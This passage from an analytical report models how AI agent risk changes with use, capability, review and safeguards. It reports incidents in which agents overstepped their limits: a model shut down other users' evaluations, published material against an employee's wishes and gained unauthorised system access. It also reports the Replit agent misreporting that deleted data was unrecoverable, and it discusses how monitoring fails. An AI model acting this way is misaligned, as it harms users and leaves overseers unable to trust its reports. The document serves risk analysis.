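Monitoring makes up for the lost approvals only if it stops enough errors. When coverage falls from 80% to 60% in the example, monitoring would have to stop 24% of the errors that get past review to bring the combined failure probability back to 0.44. It isn't possible to tell from the interruption data whether it stops that many. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user had got enough help or wanted to take the next step alone. If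 experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how many turns contain an error, which Anthropic did not measure. Experienced users may also interrupt more often just because their tasks are harder.

An interruption may also come too late. For example, a user who can undo a bad edit still can't take back an email to a customer. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of other companies' agents appeared irreversible, so late intervention can often repair the damage. This kind of monitoring belongs in a separate b after review in the equation, because review coverage includes only checks made before an action takes effect.

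People may be worst at noticing the most severe errors. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, described agent failures to 73 experienced users and asked how severe and how noticeable each would be. Participants thought the more severe failures would be harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not measure whether participants would have caught the failures. Participants who had already encountered a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who had not, which supports Anthropic's view that experience makes people better monitors.

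The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent is unsure, but gives no protection when it is confident and wrong.

### Task difficulty and running time

Reports about autonomy often cite time horizons from the AI evaluation organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,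 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, and METR (2026) notes that AI systems are usually much faster when they succeed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours when the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two figures, because the horizon measures difficulty in a test without human involvement, while turn length measures elapsed time in real use, with pauses and interruptions.

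The time a task would take a person is easy to confuse with the time an agent takes to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) described them as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. An analyst who made the same mistake could overestimate how long agents run, and therefore any measure of exposure in hours.

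The time horizon also doesn't measure how many actions a model takes. A better model can take on harder tasks, which usually need more actions, but it may need fewer actions for any given task. The horizon is a poor guide to how much checking people can give up, because it marks the task length at which the model fails half the time. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. It adds that halving the interventions an AI needs may not halve the human work, since the remaining failures will probably be more complicated.

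Researchers know the growth rate of AI time horizons more precisely than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long tasks take people changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

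Horizons may be much shorter on everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted scores on another capability index into METR horizons, but the gap is too large for analysts to forecast the length of people's real tasks from benchmark horizons.

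### Actions and agent-hours in 2026

Counting actions gives a better estimate of how many a task takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. A typical session had about four turns, so it involved roughly 40 actions.

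The number of actions per instruction depends heavily on the user. Novices in the subject of the task set off about 5 actions and experts about 12. The agent took about 8 actions when the user kept control of how to do the work, and 16 when the agent made most of the decisions about what to do. The difference between novices and experts appeared within every kind of work, so an analyst can't treat actions per task as a property of the model. The data leave out sessions that run without a user present, where coverage is probably lowest. Anthropic says these sessions are a substantial share of activity.

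Inside the AI companies, agents now work many more hours than people do. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. OpenAI's research staff used less than one agent-workday per human workday before June 2026, but 3.1 by mid-August. In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

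Ratios like these leave little time for review. A person who spends 15 minutes of each working hour checking agents has about five minutes for each agent-hour at OpenAI's ratio and two and a half at Anthropic's. These companies build the agents and are probably well ahead of most others in using them, but any company whose agent-hours grow faster than its staff hours will have to check a smaller share of the work, check it faster or automate the checks.

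## How AI comes to be trusted with higher-stakes tasks

People usually try a new AI model on work where mistakes do little harm, and give it riskier work once it has done well. The adoption threshold, L/(V + L), explains why, since it rises with the cost of failure, L. For a task with a value, V, of $100, a user needs a success rate above 50% if a failure costs $100, above 80% if it costs $400, and above 99% if it costs $9,900. A model that succeeds 75% of the time is therefore worth using only where a failure costs $100, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time is worth using in all three cases.

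Failures on the newly delegated tasks are rarer, but each one costs more. When the model is just reliable enough for the user to delegate the task, the user expects to lose $50 per task if a failure costs $100, $80 if it costs $400, and $99 if it costs $9,900. A user who waits for near-perfect reliability before delegating a dangerous task can therefore still lose more on it, on average, than on a task the model fails half the time.

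The threshold also ignores losses that fall on other people, such as the user's customers. Suppose a success earns the user $100 and a failure costs $400 in total, of which the user bears only $100. The user's threshold is then a 50% success rate. A model that succeeds 60% of the time gains the user an average of $20 per task, but causes an average net loss of $100 per task when everyone's losses are counted.

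### Irreversible actions

High-stakes tasks need their own task classes partly because safeguards that work for other tasks do not work for them. A backup cannot undo an email an agent has sent or a payment it has made to a stranger, so the backup's failure probability for such actions is 1.

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the old model from the first example, 160,000 of its 20 million yearly actions would be irreversible. At one error per 100,000 actions, these would produce 1.6 initiating events a year. Review would miss 44% of them, leaving 0.7 irreversible harms a year. The reversible actions would add 21.8 harms, for a total of 22.5.

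If the irreversible share then rises to 8%, total harms rise by about a fifth, to 27.3 a year, but irreversible harms rise tenfold, to 7 a year. An analyst who puts all the actions in one class, with a backup that fails a quarter of the time, calculates 22 harms a year before and after the change.

The classes should depend on features of the task, such as whether someone can undo the action, how much money it can move and how many people it affects. A class defined as "tasks that are hard for the model" changes with every new model, so the event rates before and after a release would cover different tasks.

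### The averaging problem

A better model can have a higher overall failure rate because users give it harder work, as in the earlier example with easy, medium and hard tasks. In the next invented example, a new model replaces an old one and hard tasks grow from 5% to 40% of use.

| Tasks | Share of use before | Failure rate before | Share of use after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
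| Routine | 95% | 1% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| All | 100% | 1.45% | 100% | 2.7% |

The overall failure rate rises from 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% to 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 6% = 2.7%, even though the rate falls for both easy and hard tasks. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. At the new failure rates, the overall rate exceeds its old level once hard tasks make up more than about 17% of use.

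A manager who looks only at the overall failure rate might conclude that the new model is worse and go back to the old one. If users then gave the old model the same work they now give the new one, the failure rate would rise to 4.6%. A developer who tests both models on the old mix of tasks would wrongly conclude that failures had fallen from 1.45% to about 0.8%, when the failure rate in real use has nearly doubled.

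Averaging causes a larger error when some failures cost more than others. If a routine failure costs $50 and a hard one $5,000, the expected loss per task rises from about $25 to $120, almost fivefold. An analyst who multiplies the new failure rate by the old average cost of a failure, about $1,757, gets only $47. The old average is too low because about two-thirds of failures used to be routine, whereas almost nine in ten are now on hard tasks.

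Whether handing over the hard tasks was a mistake still depends on how often people used to fail at them.

### What agents have the tools to change

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools for signs that agents are moving towards more consequential work. A tool is a function that an agent can call, for example to read a calendar or send an email. The tools were all public and used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They came from 19,388 servers, which are the bundles in which developers package MCP tools.

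Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or transferring money. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

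To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a work task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and then matched that task to an occupation. O\*NET scores occupations from 0 to 100 based on surveys that ask workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein counted scores below 50 as low stakes, 50 to 75 as medium and above 75 as high.

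Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with far more action tools than other high-stakes fields. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

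These figures are evidence that agents are getting more power to change things, but they don't measure exposure. A download records only that somebody installed a server, so a tool that ran once counts as much as one that ran 10,000 times. Stein's method also credits each download to every tool on the server, so someone who installs a server to read files adds to the count for its delete function. Only 3,854 of the servers had download data, and the data omit tools that run on remote computers and the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies use every day.

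The stakes scores are rough too, because they describe an occupation and not what the tool does. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, so a high-stakes score can overstate the danger. The scores can also understate it, because a tool for editing files may be rated medium-stakes and still be able to delete a company's records. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, accounted for about half of downloads by the end of the study. A user may give an agent high-stakes access without deciding to, because a browser tool that can look up a train time can also empty a bank account.

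Stein did not test whether greater reliability caused the shift toward action tools. MCP was new in November 2024, and its first users mostly downloaded tools for reading and reasoning. Tools also became easier to make, as the share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help in their code rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Better models probably made people more willing to let agents act, but the share of action tools might have risen anyway as MCP matured.

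Downloads rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, a factor of 175, while the share of action tools grew by a factor of only 2.4 over the whole study. A risk model that included the larger share of action tools but not the growth in downloads would miss most of the increase.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of outside organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills. In the model's system card, a report on its tests and risks, Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

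Anthropic compares more capable AI to an experienced mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places. The added danger can outweigh the guide's extra caution.

The guide comparison combines several effects that belong in different terms of a risk model. One effect is that people use the model more, and for more demanding work. In Anthropic's first-hand account, its staff found the early versions so reliable that they came to use the model "quite broadly", often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. This raises N and moves some of that use into task classes with higher stakes. The comparison covers the harder climbs but has no equivalent for a growing number of clients.

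Users also have less reason to watch a model that can work productively alone, so review coverage falls and b₁ rises. Anthropic adds that capable models often use complex tools in ways the average user finds hard to follow. This lowers the detection probability, so a user who checks as many actions as before will catch fewer errors.

Separately, greater capability can make each failure more harmful. For example, a model that is good at breaking into computer systems can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or ignores a limit. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview rarely took reckless or destructive actions, but that when it did, the results tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models.

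Moderate increases in usage, safeguard failures and severity can outweigh a large drop in the rate of errors per action. Suppose a new model errs half as often per action, but people give it 30% more work, its errors are 30% more likely to get past the safeguards, and each resulting harm is 30% more severe. Expected losses then rise by about 10%, since 0.5 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.10.

Anthropic doesn't give numbers for the corresponding changes with Mythos Preview, so its conclusion about overall risk is a judgement. It reports that all versions in use appeared safer than other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, on every assessment that isolated the model's own tendencies. But the automated tests were poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour occurred. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff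 use them. Like a benchmark with the old mix of tasks, the tests left out the kind of work that the new model made possible.

In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Verma and Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology argue that comparing AI to a mountain guide makes the risk look like a choice, as if people could stay off the mountain. They instead compare people who depend on AI to passengers on a plane in which the AI is the engine. Their objection matters for deciding who should approve high-stakes uses, because the people exposed to a failure may never have chosen the model. The risk is still calculated the same way, because a passenger's risk also depends on how often engines fail, how many flights there are and what happens when an engine fails.

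### Damage from agents with access to live systems

Two incidents in the system card show how an agent's access affects different terms. Both involved earlier versions of Mythos Preview.

In one incident, a researcher asked the model to end a particular evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. The model ended it in a way that also shut down all similar evaluations that other users were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. This illustrates consequence, because the damage from a single initiating event depended on how many people's work the model had the power to stop. If the model had been able to stop only that researcher's jobs, the same mistake would have done far less damage, with no change in r.

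In the other case, an employee asked for help preparing code-related material, and the model posted it on a public web page against the employee's wishes. Deleting the page doesn't remove copies that others may have made, so any later step to recover from this kind of leak will fail with a probability close to 1. Stein mentions a larger case of the same type, in which agents in live use exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

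After the Replit agent deleted a live database, it reported that the data could not be recovered. Recovery was possible, but a user who believed the agent might never have tried. A backup is less likely to help when the person who should use it relies on the agent to describe the damage, so an analyst should estimate the backup's failure probability for that situation instead of taking it from routine tests.

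Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in its internal use of the model, nearly all with earlier versions. Nobody outside the company can calculate an event rate from that count without knowing the number of actions in each task class. Public incident databases also lack the number of actions.

### Anthropic's 2026 risk ratings

Anthropic's separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses whether the model could cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. It considers both whether the model would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. Attempts correspond roughly to N × r and success to the product of the b terms, although Anthropic assesses how likely the model is to make any attempt, without a separate term for exposure. The assessment leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, so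 it covers only some of the initiating events an operator must plan for.

Giving a model more work gives it more opportunities to attempt something harmful, and reviewing its work less makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Anthropic says Mythos Preview works more autonomously than any of its earlier models and is widely used inside the company for research, model training and security. At the time, staff did not rely on Claude for any critical part of research and development without human review or other checks, but the company expected this to change as models became more reliable.

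In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its August 2026 Risk Report, it raised the rating to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, rather than to wider use. The company believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

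Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because a mistake in another company's test setup had left the models connected to the internet. In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The models were tested without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so these incidents are not evidence about event rates in ordinary use.

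Greater uncertainty can still justify a higher estimate. Suppose an analyst is sure that some harm has a frequency of 0.001 a year, and then comes to think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.02. The most likely value is still 0.001, but the expected frequency almost triples, to 0.0029. This can happen without any change in N or r, so the August rating can't be used to measure how growing use affects risk.

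Anthropic did take usage into account elsewhere in the August report, which covered Mythos 5 and a more capable model for internal use only. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic argued that risk from use outside the company was lower because customers used the models less and more cautiously. That argument will weaken if customers start giving the models more work, or more dangerous work.

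The incidents also raised doubts about Anthropic's ability to detect problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that the company found its three incidents only when it searched old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. Much of its case for low risk depends on the assumption that it would notice if its models behaved badly. If monitoring is less effective than Anthropic believed, the safeguard failure probability is higher than it estimated, even if the models' behaviour has not changed.

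## Why safeguards can fail more often as use grows

Reviewers of the old model catch 70% of the errors in the actions they check. An analyst who uses the same figure for a better model assumes that people check a reliable model as carefully as an unreliable one, that the remaining errors are as easy to spot, and that reviewers have time for the extra work. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the detection probability changes with the model. A fall from 70% to 50% would raise b₁ from 0.44 to 0.60 and harms from 22 to 30 a year, even with N and r unchanged.

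### Checking a system that usually works

People tend to pay less attention to automation after it has worked steadily for a while, which psychologists call automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) was the first study to measure its effect on performance. In four half-hour sessions, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the system missed. For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the missed malfunctions than those whose system alternated.

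The study compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it doesn't establish that people check a better system less. The effect also depended on distraction. When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very well however reliable it was. Someone who starts a coding agent and then turns to email is more like the distracted participants, who detected failures less well.

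Across 18 later experiments that varied how much of the work was automated, people with more automation generally did better while it worked, but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The loss was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, as AI agents now do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex workplaces, doubt that such experiments can predict performance there. The experiments also tested taking over a failed task, which is different from spotting a mistake in finished work.

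Reviewers may have good reason to check less as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose a careful check takes $1 of labor and catches 70% of errors, and each missed error costs $400. The check pays for itself if at least one item in 280 contains an error. If the model errs once in 1,000 items, each $1 check saves only 28 cents on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

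Even people who are trying to find errors miss a larger share of them when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this for people who label data. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the target items when these made up 10% of the total. Combining more people's judgements didn't help in that case. If each person misses a target item 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent people misses it 65% of the time. Stopping an item whenever any of the three objects would catch 78% of the target items, but would also stop more harmless ones.

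Several recent experiments tested people reviewing AI output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning one that the supplied checks did not detect, and in another two it had a defect that made the checks fail. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

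A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the effect is real, people using a more reliable model would fix a smaller share of silent defects, because they would see longer runs of correct work between visible failures.

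The agent's code was defective in four of the six tasks, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than most users do, but they had little at stake. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against Anthropic's view that people get better at monitoring agents as they use them more.

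Heavy use of AI could also erode the skills that reviewers need. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 8,000 scenarios of what could go wrong with AI agents at work, and 21.3% involved workers losing skills or the ability to oversee agents. A language model wrote nearly all the scenarios, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens.

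An AI's answers also seem to help people less when the AI is wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence. The model's help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions it got right and by 5 points on those it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could have been chance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

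Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary information, may be weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Most of the nine used crowd workers or tasks unlike the participants' own work. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs.

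Complacency alone probably won't cancel a large gain in reliability. If the new model cuts errors from 200 a year to 100, detection would have to fall from 70% to 40% before reviewers missed as many errors as they did with the old model. But complacency reduces how much use can grow before missed errors return to their old level. Use would have to double if detection stayed at 70%, but grow by only 20% if detection fell to 50%.

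### Errors that are harder to see

When a model improves, the errors that remain may be harder for reviewers to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 30% of the subtle ones. They catch 70 of the 100. A new model makes only 20 obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones. Reviewers catch each kind at the same rate as before, so they now catch 22 of 40, or 55%. The number they miss falls from 30 to 18, but an analyst who assumed they still caught 70% would have predicted 12.

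*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons why errors in AI-written research could be harder to spot than errors in people's work. AI errors may not resemble the human errors that reviewers know, and training on human feedback rewards output that looks correct to human judges. Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

The *Looks Fine to Me* experiment examines how people miss errors in plausible work. In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

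In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the required checks, but often only by rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and they misread it in five of those. The share of defects they fixed ranged from 75% in the refund task to 8% in the hardest one, so a single detection probability for "code review" would describe neither task well.

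Other evidence suggests that reviewers don't simply accept whatever AI produces. Programmers usually change a shared codebase through a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before merging it. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests from bots that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed were merged at a rate 21.5% below that of the comparison group. This could mean that people were catching problems in the bots' code, or just that there were more problems to catch. Neither this study nor *Looks Fine to Me* compared how well reviewers checked the work of stronger and weaker models. An analyst would need that comparison to predict how detection changes with capability.

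### Reviewers with too much to check

Suppose a reviewer can examine 60 items a day and catches 70% of the errors in them. If 70 items arrive and the reviewer approves the last ten unread, the share of errors caught falls to 60/70 × 70% = 60%. If 180 arrive and the reviewer still reads only 60, it falls to 23%. If one item in 100 contains an error, tripling the number of items from 60 to 180 a day raises the number of missed errors almost eightfold, from 0.18 to 1.38 a day.

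An analyst could record the unread approvals as lower review coverage rather than lower detection. Either choice gives the same b₁, but lowering both would count the overload twice.

Reviewers could instead examine every item more quickly, but they may then miss more defects. Participants in Dissanayake et al.'s study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the repair itself accounts for some of the difference. Reviewers could also let work wait, which keeps detection at 70% but limits how much useful work the agents can do.

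*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table applies the paper's review shares to an index that starts at 100 pull requests.

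| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no written comment from a human reviewer | 61 | 245 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number without a human comment quadrupled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code without a human comment probably more than quadrupled.

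It is less clear whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. AI-written pull requests also got about 9% more human comments than comparable others and took 20% longer from first human review to merging, so reviewers weren't giving them less scrutiny. According to He and colleagues, these measures miss many defects. They also estimate that reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, while total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold.

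Other companies have the same problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI-assisted pull requests are outpacing reviewers across organisations, and that the software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which surveyed 239 practitioners, recommends that projects require evidence about AI-written changes before a reviewer spends time on them.

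Replacing human reviewers with automated ones relieves the overload, but somebody has to check the automated reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that as long as a person is accountable for the result, the chain of checks ends with a human whose time is limited. More capable AI can also improve safeguards. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI reviewers caught 57–73% of the subtle errors that researchers planted in scientific papers, while the weakest caught less than 5% of the blatant ones.

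### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in teams often check less than an agent working alone, although a company might expect teammates to catch each other's mistakes. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. The data made it impossible to do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up.

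One study compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. In another task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from its model's capability or from its results on a different task.

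The teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice the harm it would do, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the work. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but only 4 points higher once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. The link between the behaviours and the scores was weaker in the recommender task. A language model labelled the behaviours from the agents' records. It had to quote evidence for its labels, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced them.

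The most reliable remedy was both to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did group chat.

A risk model should therefore not treat eight agents as eight independent safeguards. If each had an independent 50% chance of catching an error, only 0.4% of errors would get past all eight. But if every agent leaves testing the whole program to the others, they all miss the same errors. The experiments covered only Claude models and goals that could not both be met, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

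### Low and high demand

Machines can also fail in ways that make b depend on use. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a safeguard is in low-demand mode if it is called on at most once a year, and in high-demand mode if it is called on more often. The standard also has a continuous mode, for safeguards that keep a process safe as part of its normal operation.

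For a low-demand safeguard, engineers calculate the average probability that it has failed when someone needs it. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives this probability as the failure rate times the interval between tests, divided by two. A device that fails 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly has an average failure probability of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. The formula divides by two because failures occur, on average, halfway between tests, so a failure in this device goes undetected for about six months.

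Multiplying the demand rate by this probability gives 0.005 harmful events a year at 0.5 demands a year, and 0.5 harmful events a year at 50 demands a year. But the device fails only 0.02 times a year. If the first demand after a failure reveals it, and someone repairs the device before the next demand, each failure can cause at most one harmful event. There can then be at most 0.02 harmful events a year, so at 50 demands a year multiplication overstates the rate at least 25-fold.

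Under this assumption, a failure does harm only if a demand arrives before the next test. If the device fails λ times a year, demands arrive at random D times a year, and tests take place every T years, the number of harmful events per year is approximately

**λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]**

The table compares this with a device whose failures stay hidden until the yearly test.

| Demands per year | Harmful events if failures stay hidden until the test | Harmful events if the next demand leads to repair |
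|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.0196 |

The middle column matches the result of multiplication. Multiplication is correct if nobody notices that the device has failed, because the device then stays out of action for an average of six months and, at 50 demands a year, fails 25 times.

For high-demand safeguards, IEC 61508 uses the frequency of dangerous failures instead of a failure probability, as the chipmaker Analog Devices explains. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, allows either measure in high-demand mode. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, found that the choice can matter a lot. In their example of a gas flare system, raising the demand rate from 2 to 20 a year raises the required tests from about 4 to 36 a year if engineers use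 the failure probability, but doesn't change the required failure frequency. They consider 36 tests a year unrealistic and suggest giving credit for successful responses to real demands, since these also test the device.

The old model's backup gets 88 demands a year, far above the limit for low demand, but whether we can multiply demands by the probability of failure depends on why the backup fails. If one restore in four fails because the data changed after the last copy, each demand has its own chance of failure, and 88 × 0.25 = 22 failures a year is right. If the backup service sometimes stops for weeks, and the first person who can't restore a file gets it repaired, multiplying overstates the harm. An automatic monitor that has stopped detecting errors is more likely to stay broken, because a working monitor would also send no alerts if the agent made no mistakes.

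The terms of the equation therefore can't always be estimated separately. A reviewer's chance of catching an error can depend on N, because more actions mean more to check, and on r, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. A device's chance of failing on demand can depend on N × r, which determines how often demands arrive. In the example of the overloaded reviewer, a detection probability measured at 60 items a day would be three times too high at 180. Recording the workload and error rate with each measurement of b lets an analyst tell whether the figure still applies after use has grown.

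## Attackers, attempts and success rates in misuse models

Unlike an accident, misuse starts with a person's decision rather than an error. The AI model may do exactly what the user wants, so making it more reliable does not make harm less likely. A model that makes half as many mistakes deletes fewer files by accident, but it is also a better tool for breaking into a company.

The natural initiating event for misuse is an attempted attack, and its frequency has two parts:

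**Attempts per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year**

The target's defences are the safeguards. An attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them, so its success probability replaces the b terms. Capability can raise the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the success rate, as in this invented example.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 1,300 |
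| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 12 |
| Success probability | 2% | 3% |
| Successful attacks per year | 200 | 468 |

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, calls two of the changes volume uplift and efficacy uplift. Volume uplift is the number of attempts with AI divided by the number without it, here 15,600/10,000 = 1.56. Efficacy uplift is the same ratio for the probability of success, here 1.5. Successful attacks therefore grow by a factor of 1.56 × 1.5 = 2.34.

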